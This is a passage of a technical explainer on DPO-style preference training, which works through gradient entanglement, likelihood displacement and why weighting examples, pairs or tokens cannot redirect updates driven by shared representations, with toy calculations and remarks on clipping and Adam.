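# Why reweighting examples cannot fix preference-training failures rooted in shared representations

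## How preference training changes the probability of a response

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people or other models mark the better one in each pair. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. This can fail in ways that are hard to predict from the data. The model can become less likely to give the response that raters preferred, or more likely to give one that no rater saw.

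One natural remedy is to reweight the data so that some pairs count more than others. One claim is that this cannot fix failures that arise because several responses depend on the same internal features of the model. Changing the features for one response changes them for the others. On this view, a weight alters the size of the change but not which responses it affects. Whether that is right depends on exactly what the weight multiplies in the arithmetic of a single training step.

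### From hidden embeddings to a log-probability

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) divides the model into two parts. The first is a neural network that reads the prompt $x$ and the response tokens written so far, and outputs a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. The second is a matrix $W$, the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with $h$ is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one.

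The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\ln\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(W h_{x,\,y_{<k}}\big)_{y_k}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, including $W$, and $y_{<k}$ for the first $k-1$ tokens. Log-probabilities are negative, and their magnitude grows quickly with the length of the response. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69.

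Every response uses the same parameters in this formula. The row of $W$ for "not" helps determine the probability that "not" comes next at any point in any response to any prompt, and one set of network parameters computes every hidden embedding. "Shared representation" refers to internal features that several responses use, and the parameters that compute them.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

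A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$. Papers also call these responses "chosen" and "rejected", or "winner" and "loser". The two responses may come from the model being trained or from a fixed dataset.

The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the raters' choices and then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised problem has a known best solution. For a reward $r$ and a penalty strength $\beta$, the best model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the total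 rescaled to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant, a sum over all possible responses that nobody can afford to compute. The next step gets rid of it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice between two options, sets the probability that a rater prefers $y^+$ to $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference of rewards matters, both responses answer the same prompt, and so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model itself. For one pair it is

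$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Call the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the parameters its response gradient, and write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the response gradients of the pair. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,c\,\big(g^+-g^-\big),\qquad c=\sigma\big(\hat r(y^-)-\hat r(y^+)\big),$$

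where $\hat r(y)=\beta\ln\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. The scalar $c$ lies between 0 and 1. When training starts from the reference model both implicit rewards are zero and $c$ is one half for every pair. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the preferred response has since gained 30 units of log-probability on the dispreferred one: $c$ has then dropped to about 0.05. Had it lost 30 units instead, $c$ would be about 0.95. Pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order therefore get the largest updates. Note that $c$ tracks movement since the reference model, not the present ranking. A pair on which the reference model badly favours the worse answer starts at one half like any other.

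DPO already weights each example, and this weighting is useful. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a naive version of the method without it could cause the model to degenerate.

Any loss that depends on the pair only through the difference of the two log-probabilities has a gradient of the form "scalar times $(g^+-g^-)$". Razin and colleagues list IPO, SLiC, REBEL and GPO as examples other than DPO. The scalar depends on the loss. IPO uses a squared distance to a target margin, so its scalar changes sign when the margin exceeds the target, whereas DPO's scalar never changes sign.

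### What one small step does to any response

Let a training step move the parameters by a small vector $\Delta\theta$. For any response $z$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;\approx\;\big\langle g_z,\ \Delta\theta\big\rangle,$$

the inner product of the response's own gradient with the step. The rule holds whether or not $z$ appears in the training data, and it holds for responses to other prompts too. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on one DPO pair takes the step $\Delta\theta=\eta\beta c\,(g^+-g^-)$. Substituting,

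$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;\approx\;\eta\beta c\,\Big(\langle g_z,g^+\rangle-\langle g_z,g^-\rangle\Big).$$

An unlabelled response, one that appears in no training pair for that prompt, becomes more likely if its gradient has a larger inner product with the preferred gradient than with the dispreferred one, and less likely if that inner product is smaller. For the preferred response, $z=y^+$, the bracket becomes $\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$, so the change in its probability depends on the gradient of the dispreferred response. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this dependence gradient entanglement. If the inner product exceeds $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, the preferred response becomes less likely even as the loss falls, which is known as likelihood displacement.

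Rafailov and colleagues label the two terms of the DPO gradient "increase likelihood of $y_w$" and "decrease likelihood of $y_l$", where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the dispreferred one. Each label is correct for its own term, but the labels are easy to misread as describing the full update, which is the sum of both terms. That sum guarantees only that the gap between the two log-probabilities does not shrink, because the change in the gap is proportional to $\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$.

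*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies learning dynamics, meaning how training on one example changes a model's predictions on other inputs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits this influence into three factors. The prediction gap is the difference between the model's probabilities and the training example's target, and it drives the update. The similarity factor, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, consists of inner products between the gradients of the logits on the two inputs, and it determines how the update on one input affects the logits on the other. The normalisation factor comes from softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to one, so they cannot all rise.

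This expansion is an approximation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study models that refuse harmless requests, with a leftover term of order $\eta^2$, so halving the learning rate halves the effect and cuts the error to about a quarter. Razin and colleagues take the limit of vanishing steps, where the rule becomes exact at each instant. Over many steps, however, the gradients themselves change as the model learns. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), the similarity kernel stays nearly fixed only for sufficiently wide networks with suitable initialisation and small learning rates. For fine-tuning of language models, the paper relies on a weaker finding by Ren and Sutherland, that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable. This is decent support for reasoning about a step or a short stretch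 of training, but rather less for a whole run.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate of the step separately. The general rule still holds because it applies to the actual step, but the simpler version with $g^+-g^-$ is then only approximate.

### Why responses with common features have overlapping gradients

The inner products do all the work, so it helps to see what makes one large. Take a single token $a$ with hidden embedding $h$. Its gradient with respect to the unembedding matrix is $(e_a-\pi)\,h^\top$, where $e_a$ is a vector with a one in the place of token $a$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi$ is the vector of the model's next-token probabilities. For a second token $b$, with embedding $h'$ and probabilities $\pi'$, the inner product of the two gradients factors:

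$$\langle e_a-\pi,\ e_b-\pi'\rangle\cdot\langle h,h'\rangle .$$

The first factor compares the corrections for the two tokens, and the second compares the internal states in which they occur. If both responses use the same token in similar states, both factors are positive, and an update that changes the probability of one response changes the other's in the same direction.

Yuan and colleagues used the answers "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment" in a sentiment task. The inner product of the two answers' gradients is easy to calculate for the unembedding matrix alone, assuming that each word is one token, every hidden embedding has length one, and embeddings at different positions are orthogonal. At the first position, the two answers have the same embedding because they follow the same prompt. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens there, including "Positive"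 and "Negative", that position contributes −0.1 to the inner product, because raising the probability of one word lowers that of the other. At the second position, both answers contain "sentiment", in slightly different contexts. If the two embeddings have an inner product of 0.9, and the model gives "sentiment" probability one half in each context with the rest spread thinly over a large vocabulary, this position contributes $0.5\times0.5\times0.9=0.225$. The total is 0.125, so the shared word outweighs the contrast between the first words. If both answers are lengthened to "… sentiment based on my judgement", they share five words. Under the same assumptions, the total rises to 1.025, and the cosine similarity of the two gradients rises from 0.11 to 0.48.

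These figures are invented, but Yuan and colleagues observed the same pattern when they trained GPT-2 small, a small, early language model, on such answers. For the one-word answers, the cosine similarity between the two response gradients fell below zero and stayed there. It was positive for the answers with a shared ending, and higher when that ending was longer. At the token level, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those of identical words had similarities that in some cases came close to 1.

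Single-word answers are not necessarily safe. Yuan and colleagues prove that the inner product at the first position is negative, but only for a model with frozen hidden embeddings, where only the last layer learns. When the embeddings can also change, the inner product gains a second term, which compares the two tokens' unembedding rows after subtracting the model's average row from each. Words with similar meanings may well have similar rows, in which case this term is positive and can outweigh the first.

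Razin and colleagues analyse that richer case, but they also simplify it by treating each hidden embedding as a free parameter. In a real network, the same parameters compute all the embeddings, so an update can also spread in ways their formulas leave out. Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on the preference dataset UltraFeedback. The internal states therefore almost always overlap in this setting, and the sign and size of the overlap's effect depend on the tokens.

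### Where a weight can go

People reweight preference data for several reasons. Some labels are wrong, and giving doubtful pairs less weight limits the harm they can do. Some kinds of prompt or user are rare, and the common ones dominate the average unless the rare ones get extra weight. Gradients also differ in size for reasons unrelated to their importance. Yuan and colleagues often found that the gradient for the dispreferred response was larger than the one for the preferred response, which lets it dominate the update.

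A weight can act at three levels. For one pair, leaving out the common factor $\eta\beta c$, the step becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{example weight:}\quad & w\,(g^+-g^-)\\
\text{within-pair weights:}\quad & w^+g^+-w^-g^-\\
\text{token weights:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_k a_k\,g^+_k-\sum_k b_k\,g^-_k
\end{aligned}
$$

where $g^+_k$ and $g^-_k$ are the gradients of the individual token log-probabilities, which add up to $g^+$ and $g^-$. An example weight is one non-negative number for the whole pair. A weight of zero drops the pair, and a weight of two has the same effect on a step as including the pair twice in the batch. The scalar $c$ in DPO is a weight of this kind that the loss computes for itself.

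Within-pair weighting gives each response in a pair its own weight. SimPO, a variant of DPO, divides each log-probability by the length of its response. DPOP, another variant, applies an extra factor to the preferred response when its log-probability is below its starting value. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each response's gradient by its norm, which removes the difference in size between the two gradients.

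Token weighting gives each token its own weight. A second method in the same paper uses a learned mask that is meant to keep only the tokens on which the responses contrast, such as "positive" and "negative".

All of these methods rescale the training pairs' existing gradients. A directional intervention instead removes, adds or redirects components of the update, in either parameter space or internal activation space.

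## What a weight on an example can and cannot change

Take a model with only three parameters, and three responses to one prompt. The numbers are an illustration, chosen to keep the arithmetic short. The response gradients are

$$g^+=(3,1,1),\qquad g^-=(4,0,0),\qquad g_u=(0,3,0)$$

for the preferred response, the dispreferred response and a harmful response that appears in no training pair. Both labelled responses depend heavily on the first parameter. The preferred response and the harmful one both depend on the second. These overlaps are a toy version of a shared representation.

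With the common factor $\eta\beta c$ set to one, the DPO step is $g^+-g^-=(-1,1,1)$. Its inner product with each response gradient gives the change in that response's log-probability: −1 for the preferred response, −4 for the dispreferred one and +3 for the harmful one, which no rater saw. The loss falls because the gap between the two labelled responses widens by 3, even though the preferred response becomes less likely and the harmful one more likely.

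If the pair has a weight of 10, the step becomes $(-10,10,10)$ and the changes become −10, −40 and +30. In the first-order formula from the previous section, the weight multiplies every response's change by the same factor, so a positive weight cannot reverse any of the changes or alter the ratios between them. For every 4 units the dispreferred response falls, the preferred response falls by 1 and the harmful one rises by 3. A weight of zero avoids the harm, but the model then learns nothing from the pair. A weight of −1 would give +1, +4 and −3, but that amounts to swapping the labels, and the dispreferred response then gains the most.

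This conclusion holds for a single pair with a single weight, trained by plain gradient descent with small steps. It does not automatically extend to real training, which uses many pairs.

### Many pairs: weights turn the step within a cone

Reweighting can change the direction of the total update whenever two pairs push the parameters in different directions. The total step is $\sum_i w_i d_i$, where $d_i=g_i^+-g_i^-$ is the example gradient of pair $i$, again leaving out the positive factors.

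Suppose the batch also contains a pair from another prompt, with response gradients $(0,1,0)$ for its preferred response and $(0,2,0)$ for its dispreferred one. Its example gradient is $(0,-1,0)$. With equal weights, the total step is $(-1,0,1)$ and the harmful response does not move. Doubling the weight of the new pair changes the step to $(-1,-1,1)$, and the harmful response falls by 3. The weights therefore affect both the direction of the step and whether an unlabelled response rises or falls.

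Weights can change the step's direction only within limits. Every step that weights can produce from these two pairs has the form $(-w_1,\;w_1-w_2,\;w_1)$, so the first and third coordinates are always equal and opposite. No choice of weights yields a step along the third parameter alone, which would raise the preferred response and leave the other two unchanged. The set of all non-negative combinations of some vectors is called a cone. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) uses the cone of the losses' gradients to study how to train one model on several losses at once. It also uses the dual cone, which contains the directions that have a non-negative inner product with every gradient and so work against none of them.

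In practice, the cone spans few of the dimensions in parameter space. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) train on batches of 32 pairs in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*. The weighted steps from such a batch span at most 32 dimensions, while a language model has millions or billions of trainable parameters.

Weights can still matter a good deal within those dimensions. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022), which studies training that must limit the influence of any single record, compares each example's gradient with the batch average. Large gradients point roughly the same way as the average, while small ones are almost orthogonal to it or point against it. Giving the small ones large weights therefore produces a substantially different step.

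*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) weights each training example by how well its gradient agrees with the gradient on a validation set, so examples that oppose the validation gradient lose weight. For a simple network, this agreement is a sum of products with the same structure as the token and embedding similarities in the previous section. If every example opposes the validation gradient, the best the method can do is train less on them.

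Some evidence from preference training also suggests that weights change more than the speed of training. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) proposes GAPO, which weights each pair by how far its margin would shrink under a pessimistic probe shared by the whole batch. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, GAPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.0 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark after three quarters of an epoch, against 32.1 for SimPO after a full epoch. Weights based on gradient length alone beat SimPO on some measures but stayed below GAPO, whose weights also reflect how a pair's gradient is aligned with the batch. The gain is modest, and a win rate does not measure whether preferred responses kept their probability.

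### A test for whether any weights will do

We can determine exactly whether weights can repair a failure, at least for one small step. To do this, we use a table with a row for each goal and a column for each pair. Each entry is the effect of that pair on that goal, with signs chosen so that a positive effect is always the desired one. The table below includes the original pair (A), the pair with example gradient $(0,-1,0)$ (B) and a further pair with example gradient $(1,0,0)$ (C).

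| Goal | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raise the preferred response | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Lower the dispreferred response | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Lower the harmful response | −3 | +3 | 0 |

Call the table $M$ and the column of weights $w$. The improvement in each goal is then the matching entry of $Mw$. The relevant theorem concerns systems of linear inequalities, and Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, gives it as Ville's Alternative, after Jean Ville. Exactly one of two things is true:

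$$\text{either}\quad Mw>0\ \text{in every row, for some } w\ge 0,$$

$$\text{or}\quad p^{\top}M\le 0\ \text{in every column, for some } p\ge 0,\ p\ne 0 .$$

The vector $p$ defines a mix of the goals by giving each a non-negative importance. So either some weights improve every goal, or there is a mix of goals that no pair improves.

Weights that improve every goal cannot exist alongside a mix of goals that no single pair improves. Such weights would improve any mix of the goals, but if no single pair improves a mix, no non-negative combination of pairs does either. Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, calls such a mix a certificate of infeasibility. Ball proves the harder part, that a certificate always exists when suitable weights do not, by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. The theorem also covers goals of the form "do not make this worse",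 which need a weak inequality instead of a strict one. Standard linear programming software can find the weights or the certificate.

With only pairs A and B, every number in the top row of the table is negative. The certificate therefore puts all the importance on the preferred response, which no weights can raise. With pair C added, equal weights give improvements of 1, 0 and 0, but weights of 10, 11 and 9 give 6, 4 and 3. The second set improves all three goals, even though no single pair improves more than one.

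A table can also fail in a less obvious way. If we replace pair C with a pair whose example gradient is $(1,-2,0)$, its column becomes +1, −4, +6. Every goal still has at least one pair that helps it, so a developer who checked the goals one by one would see nothing wrong. But raising the preferred response now requires the new pair to outweigh A and B together, while lowering the dispreferred response requires A to outweigh the new pair. No set of weights can do both. The certificate gives the preferred response an importance of 4 and the dispreferred one an importance of 1. The weighted sum is 0 for pair A, −4 for pair B and 0 for the new pair.

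If the signs in a row were independent coin flips, a row with 20 pairs would have no positive entry about once in a million cases. Such failures can be expected more often than that because shared features make the signs agree. If every preferred response in a dataset relies on the second parameter more than its dispreferred partner does, every example gradient has a positive second coordinate. Every entry in the row for the harmful response is then negative, and adding another million pairs of the same kind would not change that. Razin and colleagues' finding that hidden embeddings nearly always overlap is some reason to expect this sort of agreement, but it does not establish it, because the tokens also affect the sign.

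The test covers only the responses in its table, and nobody can write a row for every response a model might give. Each new row can only shrink the set of weights that pass, so weights that pass now may fail when more rows are added. A certificate that no weights satisfy the listed goals still holds for any longer list that includes them.

Even when a certificate rules out every weighting, some other update may still improve every goal. Border gives a companion result, Gordan's Alternative, for steps in any direction. Some step improves every goal unless a non-negative, non-zero mix of the goals' gradients adds up to zero. In the example those gradients are $(3,1,1)$, $(-4,0,0)$ and $(0,-3,0)$. Only the first has a non-zero third coordinate, so a mix that adds up to zero would have to leave it out, and the other two cannot cancel each other. The step $(-1,-1,5)$ improves the goals by 1, 4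 and 3. The three-parameter model can therefore improve on all three goals at once, but pair A alone does not produce such a step.

When the goals' gradients cancel, the model is at what Hu and colleagues call a Pareto stationary point. No small step from that point improves every goal, whether the step comes from reweighting examples or from a directional intervention. Fixing this kind of failure takes either a different starting point, a model with more capacity, or fewer goals.

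### Splitting pairs, adding pairs and removing a direction

The test also applies to finer weights, because they only change what counts as a column. Within-pair weights split pair A into two columns, one for $g^+$ and one for $-g^-$. For the goals in the order above, the columns are (11, −12, −3) and (−12, 16, 0). Weights of 1.25 and 1 raise the preferred response by 1.75 and lower the dispreferred one by 1, which repairs the displacement. Any ratio of the first weight to the second strictly between 12/11 and 4/3 also repairs it, a range Chen and colleagues call the disentanglement band.

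The harmful response still rises, now by 3.75. The entries in its row are −3 and 0, so no within-pair weights can lower it, and only a zero weight on the preferred response can keep it from changing. A new loss function would not help either. Chen and colleagues show that a wide range of preference losses, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO, move the parameters along the same two response gradients and differ only in how much they weight each one. For one pair, choosing among these losses therefore amounts to choosing within-pair weights.

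Token weights split the columns further. Suppose one token of the preferred response contributes $(0,1,0)$ to its gradient and the other tokens contribute $(3,0,1)$. Giving that one token a weight of zero changes the plain step to $(-1,0,1)$, which does not move the harmful response. This works only if the feature shared by the harmful and preferred responses is confined to particular tokens. If every token relies on that feature a little, there may be no token a developer could safely drop.

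Results from another kind of training suggest that token weights can change an update's direction as well as its size. In *CreditFilter*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, and give more weight to tokens where the model was uncertain. All their weights are non-negative, so they never reverse the push on a token in a correct response. The weighted update moved the model's output probabilities up to 2.3 times as far as a uniform update, as measured by KL divergence, without moving the parameters any further. The most likely explanation is that the weights changed the update's direction.

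The table below collects the versions of the worked example. The last three rows involve more than weights on the original pair.

| Update | Step | Preferred | Dispreferred | Harmful |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain DPO | (−1, 1, 1) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Example weight of 10 | (−10, 10, 10) | −10 | −40 | +30 |
| Within-pair weights 1.25 and 1 | (−0.25, 1.25, 1.25) | +1.75 | −1 | +3.75 |
| Within-pair weights, second coordinate removed | (−0.25, 0, 1.25) | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |
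| Plain DPO, second coordinate removed | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Plain DPO plus pair B | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | −4 | 0 |

Removing the second coordinate is a directional intervention that stops the harmful response from rising. But fixing one failure this way can worsen another. Applied to the plain step, the removal makes the preferred response fall by 2 instead of 1, because the change in the second parameter had been offsetting part of the fall. Only combining the removal with within-pair weights raises the preferred response, lowers the dispreferred one and leaves the harmful one unchanged.

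The last two rows are identical, so adding pair B to the data has the same effect as deleting the coordinate. Hu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Projecting any non-negative combination of some gradients onto their dual cone, meaning to the nearest direction that conflicts with none of them, gives another non-negative combination of the same gradients. In the example, the gradients would be pair A's gradient and that of the goal "lower the harmful response", which is $(0,-3,0)$. The projection keeps pair A at weight 1 and adds the goal at weight one third.

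So this sort of projection is itself a reweighting, as long as the list of gradients includes one for the response that needs protection. Pair A alone does not provide that gradient. A developer can supply it as a constraint or as data, and the first-order arithmetic is the same either way. Using data requires finding or writing suitable pairs, while using a projection requires knowing which direction to protect.

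### Steps that are too large for the approximation

Everything so far relies on the first-order approximation, whose error grows faster than the changes it predicts as the weight increases. At a large enough weight, the error can exceed the predicted changes, and the sign of a change may flip.

In a simplified model where the hidden embeddings are frozen and only the unembedding matrix learns, every response's log-probability is a concave function of the parameters. A concave function never rises above its tangent line, so the true change in log-probability is never greater than the first-order estimate. If the estimate for the preferred response is negative, that response becomes less likely at every positive weight. The estimate for the harmful response is positive, but a very large step could in principle overshoot and make that response less likely, though it would be unwise to rely on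 this. In a full network, where the embeddings also learn, the true change could be greater or smaller than the estimate.

The approximation can mislead at ordinary settings too. In the sentiment experiment with GPT-2, Yuan and colleagues found that the preferred response became less likely when the answers shared an ending, as their account would suggest. But the measured gradients still satisfied the condition under which it should have become more likely. They suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose in this case, and the error has the sign that concavity would produce. The other pairs in the training data may also have affected the result, since the condition considers one pair in isolation. The inner products were a good guide to which answers were most at risk, but they predicted poorly when the preferred response would switch between becoming more likely and less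 likely.

### Clipping and normalisation

Training code often limits the size of an update, which is called gradient clipping. The effect of clipping on an example's weight depends on what the code clips.

The most common form of gradient clipping scales down the whole batch gradient when its length exceeds a threshold. *U-Clip* (2023) notes that this preserves the update's direction. Clipping can also cancel a weight's effect. In the example, the plain step has length 1.73, and a weight of 10 makes it 17.3. With a threshold of 1, both shrink to the same vector, so both produce changes of −0.58, −2.31 and +1.73. In a batch of many pairs, a heavier weight on one pair still changes the gradient's direction, but the other pairs lose influence because the total gradient's length is capped.

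Clipping each example's gradient separately is a form of example weighting. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) uses this to save time. Its algorithm computes a factor for each example, multiplies that example's loss by it and takes an ordinary gradient of the total. This gives exactly the same result as clipping the gradients one at a time. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that a low clipping threshold favours easy examples and classes over hard ones. In DPO, per-pair clipping would work against the loss's own scalar $c$, because $c$ no longer affects a pair's contribution once the pair's gradient exceeds the threshold.

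Normalising each pair's gradient to a fixed length also reweights the examples, so the total gradient stays in the cone. Yuan and colleagues propose normalising the gradients of the two responses separately, which instead sets the weight of each response within a pair.

Clipping each coordinate separately is different, because it can change the direction of a single pair's update. With within-pair weights, the step is $(-0.25,1.25,1.25)$. Limiting each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1 gives $(-0.25,1,1)$, and the preferred response rises by 1.25. If we weight the pair by 10 before clipping, the step $(-2.5,12.5,12.5)$ becomes $(-1,1,1)$, which is the plain DPO step, and the preferred response falls by 1. This is an exception to the argument for one pair, since a positive weight on the whole pair reversed the sign of the change and undid the improvement from the within-pair weights.

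### Adam

Most language model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. For every parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$. It then moves the parameter in proportion to $m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

A constant weight on the entire dataset cancels out of this formula. If every gradient is 10 times as large, $m$ is 10 times as large and $v$ is 100 times as large, so the ratio does not change. Zhao and colleagues rely on this in designing their token weights. As long as clipping is inactive, only the relative sizes of the weights affect the update. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) adds that the cancellation is exact only when $\epsilon$ is zero, so it can fail for parameters with very small gradients.

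A weight that changes during training does have a muted effect. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been constant for a long time, and in one batch it is suddenly 10 times as large. With Adam's usual settings (0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages), the next step is about 1.8 times its normal size. Some of the remaining increase is spread over the following steps, because $m$ takes time to decay. The increase in $v$ lasts longer and slightly shrinks later steps.

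The relative weights of examples still matter under Adam. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) trains forecasting models on three sources of data, some with much larger gradients than others. Adam kept the overall update from becoming too large but did not change which source dominated it. At the first step, the ratio between the sources' gradients was the same as under plain gradient descent. The paper therefore attributes the problem to the composition of the batch gradient, which example weights control.

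Adam also scales each parameter separately, which can move a step outside the cone. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) observes that after an initial period an Adam step is close to a sign step, in which every parameter moves by the same amount and only the sign of its gradient counts. In this limit the within-pair step $(-0.25,1.25,1.25)$ becomes $(-1,1,1)$, which is the plain DPO step again, and the preferred response falls by 1 instead of rising by 1.75. Real batches are noisier than this, and $v$ reflects many past batches, so the effect will seldom be this clean. The scaling can also help. If other data has given the second parameter a large $v$, Adam shrinks that coordinate, which happens to have part of the effect of a projection.

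Chen and colleagues, who trained with AdamW, describe the ratio of the two within-pair weights as "not a deterministic knob". The ratio fluctuates between steps and between pairs, and they recommend keeping it well inside the workable range.

The test for weights can accommodate most of this. At a given step, we can treat Adam's scaling as a fixed diagonal matrix $D$ with positive diagonal entries and replace each entry $\langle g_z,d_i\rangle$ in the table with $\langle g_z,D\,d_i\rangle$. Ville's theorem then applies as before, and an example weight on a single pair still rescales that pair's effects without reversing any. The running average $m$ includes gradients from earlier batches, whose weights are already set, and AdamW's weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero regardless of the example weights. Each adds a fixed amount to each row. A table built only from raw gradients, as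 in the worked example, can have the wrong signs for a model trained with Adam.

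## Separate weights for the preferred and the dispreferred response

Giving the preferred and dispreferred responses separate weights can turn a fall in the preferred response's probability into a rise, which a single weight on the pair cannot do. This works whenever the two responses' gradients differ even slightly in direction, so it is the strongest objection to the claim that reweighting cannot repair failures caused by shared representations.

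### Gradient entanglement

For a single DPO pair, let $C=\eta\beta c$ stand for the positive factors in front of the step. To first order, the two log-probabilities change by

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)&\approx C\,\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big),\\
\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)&\approx C\,\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\big).
\end{aligned}
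$$

Each response's own gradient moves its probability in the desired direction. The inner product of the two gradients appears in both lines, and when it is positive, it pushes the preferred response's probability down and the dispreferred response's probability up. This effect is called gradient entanglement. Yuan and colleagues trace it to the loss, which specifies how the gap between the two log-probabilities should change but not how either one should.

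The probability of the preferred response rises if the inner product of $g^+$ and $g^-$ is smaller than $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, and the probability of the dispreferred response falls if it is smaller than $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$. There are three possible outcomes: both probabilities move as intended, both rise, or both fall.

| Size of the inner product | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
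| Below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Above $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | falls | falls further |
| Above $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | rises further | rises |

The worst combination, in which the preferred response becomes less likely and the dispreferred one more likely, cannot occur. It would require the inner product to exceed both squared lengths, but an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths.

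The same inequality shows that plain DPO works for a single pair if the two gradients have equal length, however much they overlap. Displacement therefore requires both a positive overlap and a difference in length. Weights can compensate for the difference in length but cannot change the angle between the gradients.

How much each outcome matters depends on the data. If the dispreferred responses are unsafe, the dangerous outcome is the one in the third row of the table. If the preferred responses are human demonstrations or come from a stronger model, the outcome in the second row defeats the purpose of training on them. When both responses are sampled from a model still in training, Yuan and colleagues consider the ideal behaviour unclear, and a fall in the preferred response's probability may be harmless.

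These effects appear in ordinary training runs. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B for one epoch on TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries. With DPO, both the preferred and dispreferred responses became less likely on the evaluation set, and the dispreferred ones fell further. In another run on the same dataset, both became more likely.

### Why a shared ending lowers both responses

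In the sentiment experiment with GPT-2 small, the preferred answer gave a tweet's true label and the dispreferred answer gave the opposite one. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model before running DPO and varied only the wording of the answers. The preferred answer gained probability only when it was a single word. It lost probability when both answers shared a short ending, and lost more when the shared ending was long. They used a fourth version, "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", which added a shared opening, to compare the gradients token by token.

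A small calculation helps explain why an identical ending does harm even though it is equally good in both answers. Suppose that at some position after "Positive" or "Negative" the model chooses between two words, and both answers contain the same one. The model gives that word probability 0.6 after the preferred opening and 0.3 after the dispreferred opening. The gradients of the word's log-probability with respect to the two logits are $(0.4,-0.4)$ and $(0.7,-0.7)$. The second gradient is larger because the word was less likely there.

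If the two contexts share the two logits, an update in one carries over in full to the other. The inner product is 0.56, and the squared lengths are 0.32 and 0.98. With the common factor set to one, the shared word's log-probability changes by $0.32-0.56=-0.24$ in the preferred answer and by $0.56-0.98=-0.42$ in the dispreferred one. Where the answers differ, the preferred word's log-probability rises by 1 if the model gave the two contrasting words equal probability. Five such shared words lower the preferred answer's log-probability by 1.2, which is more than this gain.

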